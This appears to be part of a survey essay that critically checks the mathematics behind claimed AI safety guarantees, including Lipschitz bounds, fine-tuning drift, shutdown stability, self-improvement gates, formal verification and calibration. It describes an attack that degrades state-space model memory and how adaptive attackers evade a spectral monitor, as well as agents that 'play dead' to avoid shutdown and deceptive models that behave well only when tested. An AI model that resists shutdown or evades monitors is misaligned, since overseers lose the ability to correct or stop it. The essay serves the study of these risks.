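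With a generous gap of 10, the certified radius is 10/(316 × 10²⁶⁴), or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. Double-precision arithmetic can't represent a change smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶ to a number near 1. The 10-Lipschitz model has a much larger radius, about 0.003 for the same gap. But its token vectors have a root mean square of up to 1, and two unrelated vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart, so even the strict certificate is far too small to cover replacing one word with another.

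The accurate model is not necessarily fragile. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their bounds may be loose. A tight bound reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. A model with 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2.

### Where the bounds work well

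In the same experiment, capping the weights was more successful at keeping training stable. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the usual stabilizing steps and left the weights uncapped, training diverged. When they added the caps, it ran smoothly without those steps. The claim is only that training doesn't diverge, which is close to what the mathematics is about, and anyone can check it by running the training.

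Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers that each classified about 45% of test pictures correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. When the researchers altered the pictures to cause errors, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the changes grew. Luo and colleagues describe designs that keep the product of the layers' spectral norms from growing by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of vectors. Each has a spectral norm of 1, so the product is still 1 after a hundred layers.

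In control engineering, a Lipschitz constant can help explain why safety is hard to learn. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) define safety as staying out of banned states and coping with disturbances such as gusts of wind. They study simple linear systems, in which each task has its own best controller. They prove that in many cases, the function from task to controller has a larger Lipschitz constant if the controller must withstand the worst disturbance.

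Two similar tasks can then need quite different safe controllers, so an agent that has learned from examples of some tasks is more likely to get a new one wrong. This inference relies on other theoretical work that links large Lipschitz constants to difficulty in learning, but the experiments are consistent with it. A simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent in customer-management software both learned to imitate a safe teacher on the training tasks about as easily as an unsafe one. On new tasks, they imitated the safe teacher much less accurately. Slutzky and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to predict where safe behaviour will fail to carry over, not as a safety score, and then measure whether it does fail.

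### A bounded vector and an assumption about harm

Other papers attach a spectral condition to safety much more loosely. Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025), in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, consider groups of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent carries an internal vector E, intended to track how much harm its actions will do to others, and training penalizes agents for large vectors. At every step, the vector changes according to

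E(t+1) = γ · E(t) + g − α · C · E(t)

where g is a learned update and the matrix C describes which agents are neighbours. The main theorem states that E stays bounded if the inputs to g are bounded and a spectral condition holds, which requires the norm of γI − αC to be below 1.

For the proof, let ρ be this norm and K the largest size that g can have. Each step multiplies the size of the old vector by at most ρ and adds at most K, so a vector that starts at zero never grows beyond K/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and K = 1, the bound is 10.

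This argument doesn't involve harm, and it would work equally well if g were a weather forecast. A separate assumption connects it to harm. One part of that assumption is that expected harm increases with the size of E. Even if this is true, the theorem doesn't show that harm is small, because a vector of size 10 might correspond to the greatest possible harm. The assumption also puts a maximum on harm, so a bound on E adds no new limit.

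Training could also break the link between E and harm. According to an appendix, the agents learn E without explicit labels for harm. Since the penalty favours small vectors, an agent might reduce the penalty by letting E shrink towards zero while continuing to hurt the others. This would be an example of Goodhart's law.

Rathva and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. In a remark titled "Boundedness Does Not Imply Alignment", they explain that the theorem prevents numerical instability but does not guarantee an aligned policy. They present a conceptual framework without experiments, do not claim it is ready for use, and say that designers must supply the definition of harm. Stability is also useful, because a vector that grew without limit could not serve as a warning signal.

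The paper's term "Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence" implies more than its theorem proves. A system meets the definition if it has certain components and its vector correlates with predicted harm. The definition does not require the agents to do less harm. The paper also has a second theorem, about a memory component, whose guarantee does not cover the recommended settings. For typical values, the theorem requires a decay rate above 0.05, but the recommended default is 0.02. Rathva and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to watch for instability.

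### Does a minimum change of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ stop an attacker?

The spectral radius has a more direct meaning in state space models, a type of language model that compresses everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size. With each new token, the model multiplies this state by a matrix and adds new information. If the matrix has a spectral radius of 0.98, at most about 13% of the old content is left after 100 tokens. With a radius of 0.32, about 0.001% is left after ten tokens.

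*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) describes an attack on this memory. In Mamba, a widely studied state space model, each token sets a step size Δ, and the matrix is exp(ΔA), where A is fixed. A larger Δ makes the model forget faster. On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, attack prompts lowered the average spectral radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%.

Bonetto's defence monitors the radius in all 24 layers. It caught 98% of attack prompts and wrongly flagged 6% of normal ones. Against attackers who knew how it worked and imitated normal values, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 10%. This is useful evidence about one kind of sabotage, but not about harmful answers, since a model with a perfect memory can still help somebody build a weapon.

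The claims become weaker where the paper turns to certified robustness. One theorem limits how fast the spectral radius can change:

|change in radius| ≤ L_A · |change in Δ|, with L_A = ‖A‖ · exp(Δmax · ‖A‖)

For ‖A‖ ≈ 1 and a largest step size of about 10, L_A is about 22,000. To move the radius by 0.01, an attacker must therefore change Δ by at least 0.01/22,000, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Bonetto calls this amount extremely small but nonzero, and argues that as L_A grows in deeper models, even slight noise in Δ provides "a natural barrier" against precise manipulation of the radius.

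The number does not support this. Δ can be as large as 10, so the required change is about one part in 22 million of its range, which is hardly an obstacle. A larger L_A makes the required change even smaller, so the guarantee weakens as models get deeper.

The argument about noise is that if the radius were very sensitive to Δ, an attacker would need very fine control to keep it just above the alarm threshold. But L_A is an upper bound on that sensitivity, so a large L_A doesn't show that the radius is very sensitive.

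The paper notes that A is diagonal in Mamba, which makes the spectral radius equal to exp(−aΔ), where a is the slowest decay rate in A. The slope is never steeper than a, which is at most about 1 if ‖A‖ ≈ 1, so moving the radius by 0.01 takes a change in Δ of at least about 0.01. This guarantee is 22,000 times stronger than the one in the paper, but it also means that an attacker doesn't need fine control.

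Even the stronger guarantee does not stop attackers who can lower the radius by 0.66, as the attack prompts did. Other attackers kept the radius close to normal. In one test, it averaged 0.910 for attack prompts and 0.894 for normal ones. A single-layer monitor flagged 30% of the attacks and 32% of the normal prompts, so it was no better than guessing.

Another theorem states that the monitor detects every attack that damages memory, provided all such attacks push the radius below the alarm threshold. Bonetto says clearly that experiments support this assumption but nobody has proved it, and gives examples of attacks that might violate it, such as corrupting selected parts of the hidden state. A later passage nevertheless describes a slowdown of about 15% as the tradeoff for being able to "mathematically guarantee state safety". In addition, the theorem applies to a simple threshold, but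 the best detection results come from a trained classifier that combines measurements from every layer.

### Drift during fine-tuning

Spectral arguments can also exaggerate danger. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular use. Fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few directions in the space of all weights, as some experiments suggest, because a random update to a model with 3 billion weights would have only about one three-millionth of its squared length along any 1,000 chosen directions.

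In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) reply that updates aren't random and that their direction changes during training. A toy model with two weights, x and y, illustrates this. Suppose only y matters for safety, both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning minimizes the loss −x − xy. At the start, the loss slopes only along x, so the first small step leaves y unchanged. As x grows, the loss begins to slope along y as well, and training increases y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

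Their theorem extends this to large models under three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a few directions, the first fine-tuning step must almost avoid them, and the curvature of the loss must bend the path towards them with at least some strength γ. If ε is the small part of the first step that does lie along those directions, the drift into them is at least

(γ/2) · t² − ε · t − terms of order t³

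This shows that a fine-tuning run can start at right angles to the safety-relevant directions and still be unsafe. A defence that checks only the first step could miss the drift completely.

The proof doesn't show that real fine-tuning runs drift in this way. Its condition on curvature already contains most of the conclusion, and Springer and colleagues did not measure it because that would have taken too much computation. Their tests on two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, support the claim that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score, which estimates how far fine-tuning moved the weights along those directions. When they updated all the weights, the score was higher for the datasets that did more damage, with one exception. The score had no clear relationship to damage when they used LoRA, a method that needs less computation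 because it trains only small added matrices.

The fourth-power law has further limits. It applies only to early training, and it describes the drop in the probability the model gives to ideal responses, not the number of harmful answers. The abstract nevertheless says that fragility is "not a bug to be patched" and treats it as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. That claim is much stronger than a conditional theorem and two small models can support.

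If drift can damage safety, a limit on drift might seem like a good measure of safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use such a limit in a setting where it plainly can't be one. They start from VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning, and train it to refuse harmful requests while an anchor pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

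new weights = old weights + α · (update − λ · (old weights − starting weights))

If no update is larger than G and αλ is at most 1, the weights stay within G/λ of their starting values. But the starting model gave unsafe responses in 15.4% of attempts with harmful prompts, and not moving the weights at all would satisfy any limit on drift without changing that rate.

Latif and colleagues therefore measure safety separately, using 200 harmful prompts with eight responses to each. Training with the anchor lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%, compared with 13.8% without it, while accuracy on a set of maths problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. An appendix examines when a limit on weight movement also limits the change in the unsafe rate, a step that many spectral arguments about safety leave out. The measured improvement is less certain than the limit on weight movement, because Latif and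 colleagues trained each version only once and used the same AI judge for training and testing.

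## Theorems about shutdown, self-improvement and catastrophe

Connecting a bound on pixels or weights to catastrophe takes a long argument. Some papers try to shorten that argument by defining safety in terms of the feared event. For example, they count an agent as unsafe if it never shuts down, or a system as unsafe if it adopts a dangerous change to itself. Theorems that use these definitions are more directly about catastrophe, but readers still have to check what qualifies as safe under each definition and whether any real system meets the theorem's conditions.

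### Will an agent still shut down in a new environment?

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will also accept it in slightly different surroundings. They focus on shutdown because a system that can't act has no power, so almost any system that seeks power has a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent that doesn't resist shutdown could still do damage, but people could stop it once they noticed.

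In this model, the agent's surroundings are a Markov decision process, which is a set of states where each action earns a reward and leads to other states with given probabilities. Some states count as safe, and an agent that enters one can never leave, so "safe" means that the agent ends up shut down.

One theorem covers policies (rules for choosing actions) that earn close to the maximum reward. If every policy within ε of the maximum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the maximum reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average.

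The theorem requires that, if the two environments differ by less than δ, no other state lies within √δ of a safe one. For δ = 0.0001, the gap must exceed 0.01. Without such a gap, the agent can "play dead" by moving to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but offers a small chance of escape. If that chance is 0.001 per step, the agent stays inactive for about 1,000 steps and then resumes. Gunter and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, after which no near-optimal policy ever shuts down.

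Another theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model with fixed weights, and measures safety as the probability of eventually shutting down. With a single safe state, a small enough change of size d lowers this probability by less than

d · k · (1 + k), with k = 1/(1 − λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes moves among states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. The closer λ is to 1, the longer shutdown can take. If λ = 0.99, then k = 100 and the multiplier is 10,100, so d must stay below about one in a million to keep the loss under 1%.

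The size d also grows quickly with the number of states. When only the inputs change, d equals half the number of states, times a limit on how sharply the policy responds to its input, times the total distance all the states move. With a response limit of 1 and 1,000 states, which is far fewer than the possible inputs to a language model, each state can move by only about 2 × 10⁻¹² before the guaranteed loss exceeds 1%.

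Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful, and they expect the problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two move further apart. Developers can at least measure this distance as it grows.

The definition of safety is also weak. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at every step counts as perfectly safe because it will eventually shut down with probability 1. But it will run for a million steps on average and may resist attempts to stop it in the meantime. Gunter and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest extending their results to a stricter definition that requires an agent to shut down whenever somebody asks it to.

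### A risk budget for self-improvement

An agent that changes itself raises a different problem, because even a small risk per change can add up. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, imagines a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement:

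δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite

The condition on δ limits the risk, and the condition on t rules out a gate that simply stops accepting anything.

Suppose a developer allows a risk of 0.01/n² at step n. The risks over all steps add up to 0.01 · π²/6, or about 0.016, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most about 1.6%, however long the system runs. With a constant risk of 1% per step, the chance would reach 63% after 100 unsafe proposals.

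A finite total can still be dangerous. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only 0.64, but if every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that the gate accepts at least one is 50%. The condition guarantees only some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, although Scrivens writes in one place that a system meeting it is "almost surely safe".

The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes by their features when safe and unsafe changes overlap. At every step,

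tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is below 1. If the risk budget falls like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, and the overlap meets a technical condition, this inequality forces the total of the tₙ to be finite too. No such gate can then meet both conditions.

Suppose, for example, that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate that lets through 1% of unsafe changes accepts only 9% of safe ones. If it can let through only one unsafe change in a million, it accepts about one safe change in 11,500. Under the budget of 0.01/n², the acceptance rates for safe changes add up to about 0.25, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept, on average, a quarter of one change over its entire existence.

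Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem fails for some budgets that shrink more slowly, and adds a limit for finite runs. With the same bell curves and a total budget of 1 spread over a million steps, a classifier can accept at most 87 safe changes on average. That budget is very generous because it allows a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change.

The proposed solution is a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. Suppose a developer knows that the starting system is safe with a margin m, and knows a Lipschitz constant L that bounds how much parameter changes affect the system's behaviour. The verifier can then accept any system within m/L of the starting point without ever accepting an unsafe one. If it accepts half of all safe proposals, it accepts about 500,000 in a million steps.

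The contrast between classifiers and this verifier depends on whether the developer knows of a region that contains only safe changes. The verifier also sorts changes into two groups, using a single feature, their distance from the starting point. The impossibility theorem assumes that unsafe changes occur wherever safe ones do, which is false for this feature because every change close to the starting point is safe. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to a classifier that used this feature either.

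The region also limits how far the system can improve. Scrivens measures utility by the number of safe changes accepted, so a system that keeps making safe changes forever has unlimited utility even if it never leaves one small region. For a language model the size of Qwen-7B (about 7 billion parameters), the formula gives a region with room for about two training steps. To go further, the developer would have to show that a new starting point is safe.

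In an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens defines a change as safe if the model's perplexity stays below twice its starting value. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. All 50 random changes inside the chosen region passed this test. But a model could pass while becoming much better at writing scams, because scams are ordinary fluent text.

A risk budget like this would help prevent catastrophe if somebody could decide which changes are unsafe and knew the gate's error rate at each step. Scrivens assumes an oracle that correctly judges any change, but nobody has one for catastrophic risk. Error rates are hard to establish even with an oracle. At step 100, the budget allows a risk of one in a million, and to confirm that with 95% confidence, the gate would have to be tested on about three million unsafe examples without making a single mistake.

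### Alignment as a drift score

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, replace the oracle with something that a program can compute. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's current answers with its original ones:

GDI = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary

Each term measures a kind of change; the distribution term, for example, measures how the whole collection of recent answers has shifted. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to a small set of examples that people had labeled for drift. Their system stops improving an answer if its index passes the threshold.

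Self-improvement here means only that Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, answers a question, receives feedback in a new prompt and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. Across 189 tasks, the average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 for code, from 0.689 to 0.805 for mathematics, and from 0.678 to 0.704 for truthfulness. The average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas.

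A low index is weak evidence that a system has kept its goals. The meaning term is (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity between two answers, so an answer with an unrelated meaning scores only 0.5 on that term. If it also shares no words with the original but keeps its format, the meaning, structure and vocabulary terms total 0.31, well under the threshold. Changing a medicine's dose from 5 mg to 50 mg would barely raise any term. In the truthfulness tasks, a separate check of explicit rules found 170 violations, including 91 fabrications, although average drift in those tasks was only 0.354.

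The theory adds little support. One result assumes that drift can't change by more than a constant times the change in quality. This excludes the case people fear most, in which a system's aims change but its performance doesn't. The result also wrongly puts the growth of drift after C rounds at about √C when the average change in quality is zero. The bound adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, so it grows in proportion to C even when gains and losses cancel.

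Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without their safeguards, so the experiment can't show that the safeguards kept drift low. They acknowledge that the index would miss a problem already present in the original model, and that a deceptive system might evade it. They call the method a "necessary but insufficient mitigation" for existential risk. The evidence supports calling it insufficient, but the paper doesn't show that it is necessary.

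### The Alignment Trap

The same kind of leap can also lead to pessimistic conclusions. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) defines a perfectly safe policy as one that produces no harmful output for any input, and argues from a series of theorems that achieving this through machine learning is "logically impossible". The paper ends by comparing AI development to criminally negligent engineering.

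Its geometric theorem states that the safe settings of a common type of neural network have measure zero. They take up no volume, just as a line has no area, so a random choice will almost surely miss them. Yao concludes that finding a safe network with a million parameters would require around 2^1,000,000 samples.

The proof fails because it relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to a network's weights can always push its safety margin below the required minimum, ε. The proof correctly treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, but continuity contradicts this claim. If the margin is 2ε, every sufficiently small change leaves it above ε. Each network whose margin exceeds ε is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks with positive volume.

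For example, suppose a system takes a dangerous action only when w · x + b is positive, where the input x is between 0 and 1. With w = 1 and b = −3, the action would require an input above 3, so the system never takes it. If w and b each change by up to 0.1, the action still requires an input above 2.6, so every system in that range of settings is safe.

Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the theorem, though Yao presents the result as support for it. Of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This standard is looser than perfect safety, but random samples would almost surely have missed a set of measure zero. The share of random networks that are safe is also weak evidence of what training can find, because training is a directed search. It can find networks that play chess, for example, even though hardly any random network can.

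A second argument is based on the number of possible behaviours. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible cases and 65,536 ways to answer them. If only one of these behaviours is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536. But if a wrong answer is harmful in only one of the 16 cases, half of the behaviours are safe.

The argument from computational complexity is much better. For any logical formula, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. A fast method that could check any policy would therefore solve TAUTOLOGY, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

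Yao extends this to systems that may make rare mistakes, and argues that a practical standard of one failure in a billion falls inside the hard region. But for a system with m yes-or-no inputs, the proof covers only failure rates below 2⁻ᵐ. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible combinations of inputs, so a computer could test them all. For larger systems, the proof doesn't cover the one-in-a-billion standard, and about three billion random tests without a failure would establish it with 95% confidence, provided that real inputs came from the same distribution.

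Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so Yao is right to worry about the worst case. The paper is also right that a finite set of tests can't rule out a hidden trigger on some other input, and that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster from experience takes on the order of a million observations. These are good reasons to doubt a safety claim that rests on tests alone, but they don't mean the system is unsafe, because a system can be harmless even if nobody can prove it.

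### Guaranteed Safe AI

A hardness result about all policies leaves developers free to choose ones that are easy to check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers don't know;
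- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it will, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. The specification should reflect the level of risk that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. It thus expresses the standards bodies' "tolerable risk" mathematically.

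Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could hide a cryptographically hard-to-detect trigger in a model, and a deceptive model could behave well only when it recognizes a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

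The hardest requirement is the world model, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For a harm such as helping to start a pandemic, that could include the behaviour of viruses, human bodies and whole societies. Nobody has models of these precise enough for a proof, or the measurements needed to set them up. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered faults in the code, not the landing itself, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

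For narrower goals, supporters of formal verification reasonably answer that engineers can design new systems with a proof in mind instead of verifying arbitrary ones. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer refuses to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. An untrusted AI could also write a program along with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker could verify the proof quickly. AI systems have become very good at proving theorems, so writing the proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. However, the list of pathogens would still be incomplete and would omit any newly invented one.

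In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports verification as one method among several but objects to the larger claims made for it. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would make verification easier, but the conclusions would be irrelevant because running the model introduces the same rounding errors that invalidated some image certificates.

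Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and might do better to study the threats directly. This is partly right, but a written model, like a written definition of safety, lets other people find the particular assumption that is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds accepts in the talk that AI could help people write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace general AI. People will use machine learning where it works better, and a simple loop that requests the next action from a tool and carries it out turns the tool into an agent.

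### When the proof's assumptions are wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million. That number can't be the final answer because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*, a calculated probability is the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

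Let q be the chance that the argument is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is

(1 − q) · P(catastrophe if sound) + q · P(catastrophe if flawed)

If the proved limit is 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, the case the proof covers adds at most about 0.000001 to the overall probability. If nothing is known about the other case, the probability of the outcome there could be as high as 1, so that case could add 0.01. The evidence therefore supports an overall limit of about 1%, 10,000 times the proved figure.

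Improving the proof hardly helps. Lowering the verifier's limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would leave the overall limit at about 1%, while halving the chance of a flaw in the world model would cut it to about 0.5%. Developers in this position would therefore gain more from checking the world model.

The 1% is the probability that the safety argument is flawed. Treating it as the probability of catastrophe assumes that every flaw leads to disaster, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If catastrophe had a probability of one in a thousand when the argument was flawed, the overall probability would be about 1 in 90,000.

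Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Without further evidence, that figure would hold as an overall limit only if the chance of an error in the physics were also below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even an argument with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong would support a limit of only 10⁻⁹.

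A 1% chance of error looks too low for theorems about AI safety. Yao's geometric proof has a gap, one of the drift bounds in *SAHOO* is wrong, and a printed condition in one of the jailbreak certificates is also wrong. Software that checks each step of a proof can catch mistakes like these, but it can't detect that a world model left out the attacker's method or that a specification counts a million steps of resistance as a successful shutdown.

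A second argument for safety can lower the overall limit if it is independent of the first. Suppose two arguments are each enough to rule out a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 0.01%. If the arguments share a world model and any flaw would be in that model, the chance is still 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about redundant components, such as a car's camera and radar, whose failure rates multiply only if they fail independently.

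## Statistics on held-out data: calibration

Researchers can run an AI system on held-out data, which are examples they didn't use in training, and count the outcomes. A proof about the system depends on a mathematical model of the world that somebody has to check, and counting avoids some of that work. It also doesn't require a theory of why the system fails, but the counts describe only cases like the ones in the sample.

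Counts are well suited to checking stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, write this as

E[Y | f(X) = γ] = γ for every value γ that f gives

Here f(X) is the forecast for case X, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

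### Two ways to score a forecaster

Suppose a monitor forecasts the chance that a delivery robot will hit something on each of 100 trips:

| Forecast | Trips | Collisions | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the forecast and the observed rate, with each row weighted by its number of cases. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07. Real models give thousands of different probabilities, so researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed rate.

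The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

(1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

When the forecast is 80%, a collision adds 0.04 to the sum and a trip without a collision adds 0.64. Over the 100 trips, the Brier score is 0.176. Lower is better for both measures.

If the monitor instead forecast the overall collision rate, 29%, for every trip, its ECE would be zero, but its forecasts wouldn't show which trips are dangerous. Its Brier score would rise to 0.206, because the Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell cases apart. This is why more accurate models tend to get better Brier scores.

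### How calibration came to mean safety

*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) uses "safe" in a technical sense unrelated to injury. A decision-maker knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to some set, and picks a convenient distribution to work with. That choice is safe for a particular prediction if, whichever distribution in the set is true, the results are on average as good as the decision-maker would expect if the chosen one were true.

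Suppose a machine has a fault on 10% of days and a warning light that is on half the time, and nobody knows whether the light is related to faults. The manager ignores the light and assumes a 10% chance of a fault every day. If each fault costs $1,000, the manager expects to lose $100 a day, which is correct however the light behaves. But suppose a fault costs $10,000 when the light is on and $1,000 when it is off. The manager now expects to lose $550 a day, but the true average is $1,000 if every fault happens with the light on. The manager can safely use the 10% forecast to predict costs only when the cost of a fault doesn't depend on the light.

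Grünwald arranges such guarantees in a hierarchy. Distributions that are reliable for any task are at the top, and those that are right only on average are near the bottom. Calibration lies in between, and Grünwald calls it a minimal requirement. A forecaster in the Netherlands who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is roughly calibrated but not much use. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a "safety statement" listing the conclusions that people can safely draw and in what sense, but admits that the theory is too complicated for this to catch on yet.

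Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, make a much broader claim. They propose a score, the Entropic Calibration Difference (ECD), and say it can show whether a model is "safe" to use. The idea comes from target tracking, which estimates the position of moving objects from noisy measurements, and where overconfidence is considered worse than hesitation. For yes-or-no questions, the score is

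ECD = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

A forecast of 99% adds 4.55 to the sum if the event doesn't happen and subtracts 0.05 if it does. A positive average means overconfidence, and Sumler and colleagues interpret a score near zero as "safe".

ECD picks up mistakes that ECE dilutes. A classifier for Portuguese hate speech had an ECE of 0.077, which the paper describes as very well calibrated overall, but its ECD was 0.48 because it was sometimes confidently wrong. A cat-versus-dog classifier had an ECD of 0.06, and the paper concluded that this classifier was safe to use.

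Mistaking a cat for a dog harms nobody, so "safe" can only mean here that the program isn't overconfident. The formula has no term for consequences. Sumler and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a plane can safely land. The formula adds 4.55 for a 99% forecast that landing is safe when it is unsafe, and the same amount for a 99% forecast that landing is unsafe when it is safe. The first mistake could cause a crash, while the second might only make the plane circle and try again.

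A score of zero is also easy to get. A model that always answers 50% gets one, as Sumler and colleagues acknowledge, and so does every perfectly calibrated forecaster, including one that gives every case the same probability. Errors can cancel out too. For example, about 16 correct answers at 78% confidence offset one wrong answer at 99%.

Calibration has many definitions, and a system can meet one and fail another. Derr and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin system that predicts each student's chance of graduating from high school on time and sorts students into risk categories. The graduation rate among students with a given forecast doesn't match the forecast. But students in the high-risk category graduate least often, so officials who use only the categories may get what they need. Derr and colleagues conclude that no single definition seems to be right. They also put "trustworthiness",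 which people often take calibration to guarantee, in quotation marks.

### Forecasting when a car will leave the track

Calibration can support a safety claim if researchers define the failure beforehand and forecast it. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) does this for three systems that steer by camera images. A simulated racing car fails if it leaves the track, a simulated cart balancing a pole fails if the pole tilts by more than 6 degrees, and a small physical "donkey car" fails if it crosses its lane boundary. A predictor uses recent images and steering commands to estimate the probability that the system will be safe a given number of frames later.

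Mao and colleagues divide their data into four parts. They train the predictor on one part and use another to correct its probabilities, for example by lowering forecasts of 90% if only 75% of those cases turn out to be safe. A third part gives error bounds, and the fourth is for the final test. The correction greatly reduced the ECE of their simplest predictor, a single network that goes straight from images to a forecast:

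| System | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Donkey car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

It didn't always work so well. Another predictor for the donkey car still had an ECE of 0.21 after correction.

The paper calculates error bounds by sorting the forecasts into bins and repeatedly drawing samples from each bin. It compares each sample's average forecast with its share of safe outcomes, then chooses a bound that about 95% of these gaps stay within. The average bound for the racing car was 0.092, so a typical forecast of 85% becomes a range from about 76% to 94%. On the test data, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of cases for all three systems.

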